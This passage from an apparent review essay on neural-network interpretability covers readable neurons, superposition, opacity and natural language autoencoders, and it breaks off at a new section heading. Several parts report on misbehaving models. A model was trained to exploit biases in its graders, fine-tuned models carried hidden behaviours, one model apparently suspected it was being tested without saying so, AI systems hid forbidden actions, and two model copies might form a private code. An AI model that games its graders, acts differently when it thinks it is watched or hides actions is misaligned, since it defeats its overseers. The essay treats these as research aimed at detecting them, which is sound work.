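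The tools of the time help to explain the mistake. Feature visualisation starts from noise and gradually adjusts the pixels to maximise a neuron's activation. The resulting picture can include features that raise the activation but aren't what the neuron detects. ImageNet is full of animals (about 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds), so whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures, and researchers took the neuron for an animal detector. According to Gao, Cammarata's team constrained the synthetic images to activate the network much as real photographs do. The team also looked for the images that suppressed the neuron most, so that an explanation had to account for both what activated the neuron and what suppressed it.

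If the neuron responds to V shapes rather than to cats and cars, it should also activate for V shapes unrelated to either, as it does for the fireboat. Such examples are stronger evidence if the researchers settled on the rule before they saw the pictures.

The other classic example comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 article that Cammarata wrote with Chris Olah and others. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. *Zoom In* interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Gao describes a new interpretation in which the "dog" neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera, and the car signal picks up the information that the object faces forwards before continuing to the circuits that classify cars and dogs. Cammarata never saw another circuit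 of this kind and knows of no other published example.

Losing both examples weakens the original case for superposition but doesn't affect the later evidence from language models, such as the neurons Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words.

### The last layer of InceptionV1

Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. Cammarata blames design faults in the architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow. He also says weak tools made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

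Engineers have since redesigned image networks to help deep layers learn, without trying to make them readable. Cammarata applied such improvements to InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the improved network's last layer are easily interpretable, and that the network is broadly readable throughout. Gao gives a similar figure for modern architectures such as ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022.

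This is the essay's best argument against superposition as the cause. If the old network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, the new one should have had the same shortage. But changing the architecture can also change which features a network learns and where it stores them, so the comparison does not show that the same features stopped overlapping.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A shortage of neurons made the concepts coarser but did not mix unrelated ones. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a shortage of dimensions made the network store separate features along overlapping directions. But those features were unrelated, whereas two makes of car are similar enough that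 a network loses little by treating them alike.

### How a neuron's responses spread

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron first responds to one kind of input, then during training comes to respond to related inputs, and then to inputs related to those. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would call it polysemantic. Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and extends to yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

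Under superposition, two features can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, so an observer can learn almost nothing about either from the pairing. If the neuron instead developed through recursive generalization, there is a reason for each new response, and someone who knows the neuron's history can follow it.

Such histories are poor evidence when someone constructs them afterwards, because enough small steps can connect almost anything to anything, including rapeseed to broccoli. Watching the neuron during training is a better test, since each new response should grow out of one the neuron already has. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and saw their responses spread to reasonable, closely related things. A useful control would mix the responses of two neurons at random and check how often people find an equally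 convincing chain between them.

Even a correct account of how training shaped a neuron may not help someone who has only the finished network. To understand why a neuron fires on "do it yourself", an expert must first learn how training produced that response. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' terms, part of the network's inference-opacity then comes from its training-opacity.

### Neurons in language models

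In most current language models, a neuron takes the layer's input x and computes

a = silu(g·x) · (u·x)

The neuron computes its activation a = silu(g·x) · (u·x) from the input x, then adds a·w to the residual stream, the model's running total. Here g, u and w are lists of weights, fixed after training. Because silu(z) = z · sigmoid(z) is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative, silu(g·x) acts as a gate. If g·x = 3 and u·x = −2, a is about −5.7. If g·x = −3, the gate is nearly closed and a is about 0.3. When the gate is open, the neuron can push the total along w or in the opposite direction, depending on the sign of u·x. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles.

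In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4%. Counting by pole is generous, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles counts as two readable poles. Yet two unrelated features at opposite ends of one dimension were among the simplest cases of superposition in the toy models.

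The percentages also depend on the threshold for counting an activation. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, so a lower threshold gives it more jobs. The auditing tool also wrongly listed some "unrelated jobs" for this neuron. In those cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata writes that a closer look nearly always resolves such cases, and that among strong activations in some small samples about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. The neurons that the tool passed need the same second look, because rechecking only the ones it failed can only raise the share counted as readable. He treats the figures as a rough guide, and added one because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without it.

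In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more careful measurements on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team also works at Goodfire and includes Cammarata. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks (the experts), and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The paper makes three claims about the neurons inside these experts.

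The expert neurons are sparse. Setting the weakest 92.2% of their activations on each token to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Individual neurons can also be described. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these uses into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method gives more weight to a neuron's function than to the similarity of the texts that activate it, so a neuron may still be readable even if those texts look unrelated. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

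Finally, individual neurons are predictable. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it, which a judge model then had to use.

| Test | What the judge model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | says whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% correct, against random text |
| Simulation | predicts the activation at each token where the neuron is strongly active | recovers 73% of the recoverable damage |
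| Synthesis | writes text to activate the neuron | stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be recovered. A simulation score of 73% then means that replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones recovers about 0.006.

Synthesis is the most demanding of the three, because a description that only fitted old examples would be unlikely to produce text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in such a large body of text. Detection is the easiest, because a description such as "text about Colorado" will pick out the right passages from random ones even if the neuron responds only to some narrower aspect of Colorado. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that SAE directions held close to their random starting values score nearly as well for interpretability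 as trained ones. Tigges and colleagues ran random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the headline scores in their abstract cover only neurons, so those scores do not establish that neurons are better units than other directions.

Earlier work from outside Goodfire, predating the essay, also supports sparsity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as SAEs do, and used neurons to trace circuits, the chains of components behind a particular output. If that holds generally, SAEs are worth using only if their features are clearer than neurons, since their descriptions are no sparser.

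### Reading a neuron by what it adds

Even if a neuron fires on many different inputs, it can only add multiples of one vector to the output. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), which they wrote for Anthropic's Fellows Program.

One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so a researcher relying on it would have missed the connection. The neuron adds "John" by adding −w, because the gate is open only when the activation is negative.

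To turn such a vector into words, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens, a method that Elie explains in *J-space, open models*. Researchers make a small change to the residual stream at one layer and record how the final layer changes. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix J, which describes the typical influence of that layer on the last one. If U is the matrix that converts the final layer into a score for every token, then U·J·(a·w) estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. The estimate describes an average context and can only express effects that show up as tokens. For example, a neuron that helps the model keep track of sentence structure might not correspond to any informative word.

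In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The test concerns only what a neuron adds, so the John neuron passes even though it fires on two unrelated topics. Anyone predicting when it will fire still has to account for both topics.

Shone and Dunlap also tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing throughout the model. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would mean researchers need a new dictionary for each one.

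The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether neurons can be used to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and their J-lens readouts. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neither use requires labels or extra training, so neurons are most attractive when there is no labelled data.

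Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. This comparison is harder with SAEs because two training runs may not produce the same latents. Their test models included cases of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons already had. This agrees with the OpenAI study of the "toxic persona" feature, in which training on bad data strengthened a direction the model already had.

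### From readable neurons to readable computations

Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain how they produce an answer together. The eleven-parameter network for "if x then y else z" had only two hidden units, but a reader still had to work out how one cancelled the other to understand its output. Facts in a language model involve many more neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter a large number of them before a model answered a factual question wrongly. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap call such facts distributed but still readable. This answers the objection that a distributed fact must be spread over meaningless pieces. However, a list of related concepts doesn't show how much each one contributes, or what the model would do if some of them supported different answers.

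The number of neurons to combine is large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the sparsity test from one model to 23, measuring how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the four model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total.

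| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed for one token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Describing each neuron the largest model needs for one token in ten words would take nearly three million words.

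The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse when all its experts are included. Tigges and colleagues had left one shared expert, which is active on every token, untouched. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%. Inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons look unusually selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where routing depends much less on what the token is. It also plans a labelling study that would be the first test of the 90% figure by people outside Goodfire.

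A small average rise in loss can hide large changes on rare inputs, which are often the ones that matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the original aim of interpretability research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. Descriptions that work well on ordinary text may not cover such behaviour. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the methods apply to their unpublished architectures.

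Established researchers were unenthusiastic about the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because a short description of a neuron explains very little of the computation it takes part in. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

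Readable neurons would not refute superposition either, because the two can coexist. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and each neuron writes its own vector into a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles. If most neurons add one distinct concept, as Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap suggest, then the residual stream stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is superposition. The only exception would be if many of the 458,752 neurons across the model's 32 layers wrote nearly the same vector. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as with the rotated features described earlier, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives further examples.

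So the neuron studies challenge superposition as an explanation for why individual neurons look incoherent, but not as an account of the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs. Other work at Goodfire supports this view. Goodfire's *The world inside neural networks* describes concepts that form curves and surfaces in a network's activations, such as a smooth curve for the years of history and a surface on which colours are arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, says the neuron layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, but he expects researchers to need different tools for the residual stream and for attention.

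## The case that size and non-human features limit understanding

People may be unable to understand a network even after they find its readable units. A model can have so many parts that nobody can follow it, even if each part is clear. Some of the features that make a network accurate may also match no human concept, and separating them neatly would then produce only a list of unfamiliar items. Researchers who read individual neurons and those who look for features along shared directions disagree about where the readable units are, but both expect that finding them will let people understand the network.

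### Adding one property to a transparent model

Søgaard, who distinguished inference-opacity from training-opacity, proposes testing what causes each by adding one property of deep networks to a transparent model. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. Removing a property from a deep network would be less informative, because another cause could keep the network opaque.

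Søgaard starts with decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, which experts usually consider transparent when small. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. A naive Bayes classifier records how common each input property is in each class and multiplies these probabilities to choose a class.

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
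| Size | yes | no | naive Bayes with a billion parameters |
| Continuous values | no | no | a rule with cut-offs for height and age |
| Nonlinearity | no | no | a small tree for coloured shapes |
| Parameters without a defined meaning | no | no | a node for mass, computed as volume times density |
| Incremental training | no | yes, if the order of the data matters | a network with two weights |

The decision tree for coloured shapes puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. This is XOR, so the tree is nonlinear, but it is easy to follow.

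Søgaard argues that size can limit understanding even of naive Bayes, which seems to be a counterexample because a reader can look up each parameter separately. When naive Bayes classifies a short film review, we can explain the verdict by saying that eight positive words outweigh four negative ones. As reviews get longer, the words that matter become too many for a person to keep in mind, and not every problem can be solved using only a few words. Training is still easy to explain, since each parameter is a proportion that anyone could check by counting in the data.

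Incremental training has the opposite effect. A deep network updates its weights on small batches in random order, and each weight may depend on that order. Even with two weights, nobody can say how the data produced their final values without a record of the whole run. But this does not affect inference-opacity, because the network would be just as easy or hard to read if random initialisation had produced the same two weights. By this argument, a neuron's history may help someone find a good description of it, as Cammarata suggests, but cannot itself make the finished network opaque.

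Nonlinearity is the most contested row. Søgaard's example chains two thresholds:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

A reader can work out that the result is x up to 15, then 4x + 3 up to 30, and 12x + 19 above that. Søgaard concedes that a long chain would be unreadable, but attributes this to its length.

Length and nonlinearity are hard to separate, however. Each extra threshold can double the number of cases, so 20 thresholds can produce up to about a million. In naive Bayes, each word carries the same weight whatever the other words are, but in a network the effect of one input depends on the others. Zerilli, another philosopher, therefore argues that a large linear model can still be inspected piece by piece, unlike a deep network. Søgaard answers that any deep network can be rewritten as a decision tree, so its steps are just as inspectable.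 But the tree may be enormous, which suggests that nonlinearity determines how quickly size becomes a problem.

Søgaard also offers a bolder hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. The eleven-parameter network for "if x then y else z" fits this, since a little arithmetic explained its answers. The hypothesis doesn't imply that every large model is impossible to explain. Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition had far too many weights to read one by one, but two trigonometric identities and five frequencies account for most of what it does. The length of the shortest accurate explanation matters more than the number of parameters, and nobody knows how long that explanation would be for a large language model.

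### Mislabelled images that teach the right classes

The best-known evidence that networks use features people cannot see comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these alterations often work by changing features that really do predict the class.

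For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature f useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. The feature is robust if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each input. A useful feature might not be robust if, for example, it adds up faint evidence from all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. An opponent can change each number by an invisible amount that pushes the sum towards the wrong class, and together these changes reverse the sum's sign.

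To test whether networks learn from such features, they built a training set in three steps:

1. Take a classifier trained in the ordinary way, and choose a target class at random for each training image.
2. Change the image slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10 the change amounted to about 2 brightness levels out of 255 per number, if spread evenly.
3. Label the changed image with the target class.

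In the training set, a picture that clearly shows a dog may be labelled "cat". Researchers trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. In a second version, they labelled each training image with the class that follows its true class in the list. A network trained on that version would get every test image wrong if it relied on what people see.

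| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, ImageNet with a few broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks must have learned from the invisible changes, and what they learned also worked on unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a faithful explanation of a network trained in the usual way may have to include features that mean nothing to people. They argued that researchers who want explanations that are both faithful and meaningful must change how they train the network.

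The journal *Distill* published several replies that year. Goh found that the random-target images also contained faint traces of robust features, which explained part of the 63.3% but not the result with the next class as target. Wallace showed that this kind of learning doesn't require adversarial changes. He trained a network briefly, kept only the training images it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these alone scored about 50% on CIFAR-10. Wrong labels from a partly competent network evidently carry information about how it classifies images in general, which a second network can learn. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are simply errors.

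Later work raises doubts about how useful the invisible features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that these features were much less useful to networks trained without labels, such as those that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, while robust features remained useful. The invisible features may therefore be shortcuts that suit classification rather than general properties of the things in the photographs. People are also slightly sensitive to them. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that people who had to choose which of two altered images looked more like a cat picked the one altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

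Superposition is another possible explanation for adversarial examples. If features share directions, an attacker can make many tiny changes that each interfere slightly with the same feature. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition set in. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) reports that training a toy network to resist attacks reduced superposition, with signs of the same effect in an image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues (2025) report that networks trained on similar data arrange their overlapping features in similar ways, which would explain why an attack on one network often works on another.

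If this explanation is correct, many adversarial changes work through interference between ordinary features, and a good way of separating those features would make them readable. The explanation accounts less well for the result with mislabelled training sets, because it isn't obvious how interference inside one network would help another learn to classify unaltered photographs. That result remains the stronger evidence for useful features that people overlook, at least in image classifiers.

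### Success without a human concept

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes a more general version of this worry. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. Researchers use the name for networks that score well by relying on accidental cues and then fail on other data. Boge considers the opposite case, in which a network relies on features that generalise well but that no human has the concepts to understand or even identify.

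Boge argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", internal structures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people, but that fail in ways real concepts would not. His leading example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Earlier that year, a member of the Foldit project, in which volunteers solve protein puzzles, had written that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly improving understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

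In 2018, particle physicists Chang and colleagues trained a network to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions, and found out what it had learned by removing information about one physical quantity at a time. To remove a quantity, they reweighted the data until all its values were equally common. For one version of the particle, removing information about its mass was enough to destroy the network's ability to detect it. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which the particles flew apart.

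This method works only for quantities that physicists already know to remove. Boge worries about a network trained on poorly understood data, where nobody has a list of candidate quantities. He presents this case as hypothetical, so it is a reason for concern rather than evidence that such features exist.

Chess provides a partial test, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, plays better than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted ideas from it and tried to teach them to people. For a given position, AlphaZero compares possible continuations. They searched its activations for directions with few nonzero entries on which the continuations it preferred scored higher than those it rejected. They then applied two filters:

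- **Novelty.** The direction had to be easier to express with activations from AlphaZero's own games than with activations from human games.
- **Teachability.** An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, trained on positions that illustrated the idea, had to choose the full version's moves more often in other positions that used it.

In the study, four leading grandmasters each worked through a set of puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then worked through new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles.

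The study had no control group that practised without seeing the solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The filters also removed any idea that another network couldn't learn from examples. The result is still evidence against the claim that people can never understand a feature if they have no concept for it. However, the grandmasters learned from examples instead of definitions, and someone can find the right move without being able to explain why AlphaZero chooses it.

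### Explaining by leaving things out

One reply to the argument from size is that understanding rarely requires a complete account. We can learn what happens in a long novel, and why, from a summary that omits nearly every sentence. Søgaard also proposes treating the explanation of a network as a summary. The aim is to find a smaller model that minimises a weighted sum of its size and its disagreement with the original. Giving size more weight makes the account more readable but wrong more often.

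A large network has to be simplified drastically before a person can understand it. Some pruning methods remove 19 out of 20 weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network with a million weights then still has 50,000. Heat maps showing which parts of an image affected the answer are much simpler, but often unreliable. However, a far smaller network trained on a large one's outputs can sometimes behave almost the same way, which suggests that the behaviour of some large networks has a shorter description than their weights.

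Simon and colleagues, who see complexity as the central obstacle, also argue that a theory of deep learning "should not aim to describe everything", since a map at full resolution would be as large as the world. Their example is physics, where a theory of gases predicts pressure and temperature without following every molecule. They expect a theory of deep learning to predict coarse quantities, such as the average error or how quickly a network learns, and leave the study of particular networks' parts to interpretability research.

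Whether a summary is good enough depends on its purpose. A language model's average loss does little to explain why it gave one user a dangerous answer, just as the pressure of a gas does not describe any one molecule. Safety researchers often need to explain such rare cases, which summaries tend to leave out.

### Turning activations into text and back

The most ambitious attempt at automatic summaries is the natural language autoencoder, developed at Anthropic by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). It turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, whereas someone must still interpret the directions an SAE produces.

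It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and produces a vector ĥ. Training changes both copies to bring ĥ closer to h. The score is the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

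where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Without training for this task, the verbaliser produces nonsense, because the model has never received an activation from its own middle layers as an input word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that allowed good reconstruction, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

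The two copies could develop a private code that allows good reconstruction from text people can't read. In some early runs without the preparation, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstruction. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

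They also tested whether the descriptions affect the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and usually rhymed it with "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

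The edit had put "mouse" into the description, so it might simply have made that word more likely. A second test avoided this problem. The model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

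The descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

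In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's training had included documents about a fictional study of biases in the programs that grade AI answers, and further training had taught it to exploit those biases. With natural language autoencoders, agents could identify this cause without seeing the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model, so its weights contained traces of the fictional study.

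### Fluent descriptions that are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements. One, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations, and that statements repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

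The training method helps to explain this. It rewards a description for helping the reconstructor get close to the right vector, whether or not the description is true. If activations for different sources on Korean history are similar, naming the wrong source may barely reduce the reward. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular statement was true.

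The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can make plausible guesses that go beyond what the activation contains. Readers can check a claim about the input against the text, but they have no direct way to check a claim that the model suspects a test or plans to deceive, which is the kind safety researchers most want to verify.

The researchers looked for indirect evidence that the model suspected it was being tested. They marked a transcript if the description at any of 50 random tokens mentioned a test. They marked 4% of real coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate. These results support comparisons between conditions but don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

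The method also requires a lot of computation and is limited in scope. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript could produce five million tokens of text, which a reader would need summarised. Each description covers a single layer at a single token and doesn't explain how the model computes its answer. The verbaliser that writes the descriptions is roughly as large as the model under study and is also opaque, so the reader has to rely on one opaque network to understand another.

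### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now puts more effort into research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

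Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but says that translating activations into text is proving feasible. Anthropic now monitors its deployed models with systems based on such translation tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

The decision is also a response to urgent problems. Newer models can solve harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems or hidden forbidden actions, and researchers need to investigate why. A laboratory might put such work first even if it thought a complete explanation was possible. The decision therefore supports the argument from size only to the extent that it reflects years of slow progress by researchers who were strongly motivated to succeed.

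### Understanding the world with an opaque model

Scientists often care less about a network than about what it predicts, such as a disease or a protein. Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can understand such a phenomenon through a model they can't read. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can. On this view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real phenomenon.

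Sullivan draws a comparison with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coin stand for two groups of people on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, even though no coin needs a majority of its own kind around it to stay put. Someone can learn from this without knowing which programming language ran the model or where each coin moved. But to explain segregation in any actual city, the model needed evidence that people's preferences about neighbours influence where they live, not more detail about the program. Researchers gathered that evidence only years later.

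Boge accepted part of this argument in his 2022 paper on deep learning. He agreed that scientists needn't know in detail how a network learned, but argued that they may not know what it learned either, which is a separate problem. In Schelling's model, the designer wrote the rule and decided that the coins stood for people. A network's weights have no such assigned meaning, so scientists must interpret its results through what they already know about the data.

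The disagreement is therefore about whether scientists can gather evidence for the link without first identifying the feature. When they have labelled the data themselves, they often can. A medical network that predicts diabetes from patient records uses a category that doctors already understand, and they can run trials on the factors it seems to rely on. Boge's difficult case is a network that groups particle collisions without labels and picks out a cluster that no theory predicts. Physicists could repeat the experiment and confirm that the cluster is real. But to explain it, they would need to know what its members have in common, which the network's grouping would not reveal.

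## Whether generalising well makes a network harder to read

The features that let a network do well on new data are also the ones people struggle to read, so the two problems may be linked. Accuracy might depend on dense, overlapping storage of features, so that more readable networks would be less accurate. Or better networks might have better organised features, which would make them easier to read. A third possibility is that networks with very different internals can perform equally well, in which case we could infer little about readability from performance. There is evidence for all three views, most of it from small models.

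### The benefit of superposition

Overlapping features are hard to read, but overlap may help a network perform well. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore studied this using a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features occur much more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. With strong decay, a layer of width m stores roughly the m most common features and drops the rest. With negative decay, which pushes the feature directions towards length 1, the layer stores nearly all the features along overlapping directions.

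A network that drops features has a loss proportional to how often those features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls with the network's width m as m^(−(α−1)). For α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 29%.

A network that stores all the features loses accuracy because the features interfere with each other, and the squared error is proportional to the square of their overlap. When the feature directions are well spread out in m dimensions, where m is the network's width, the squared overlap averages about 1/m. The loss therefore falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it. This scaling held for many distributions of feature frequency, and at equal width, networks with more superposition had lower loss.

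To test the prediction on language models, Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of four open families, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, to

loss = C/m^a + a part that does not depend on size

The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Published results for Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models implied 0.88 ± 0.06.

The match is good, but wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Liu and colleagues also treated each token as a feature and found that the squared overlaps between token directions fall roughly as 1/m. Random directions would show the same pattern, so this result shows that the directions are spread out but not that training arranged them well.

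At a fixed width, more superposition lowers the loss. But when width varies, the widest models have the lowest loss, and any two token directions overlap less in them. These results do not imply that better models are harder to read, and Liu and colleagues did not measure readability.

### Training with most weights at zero

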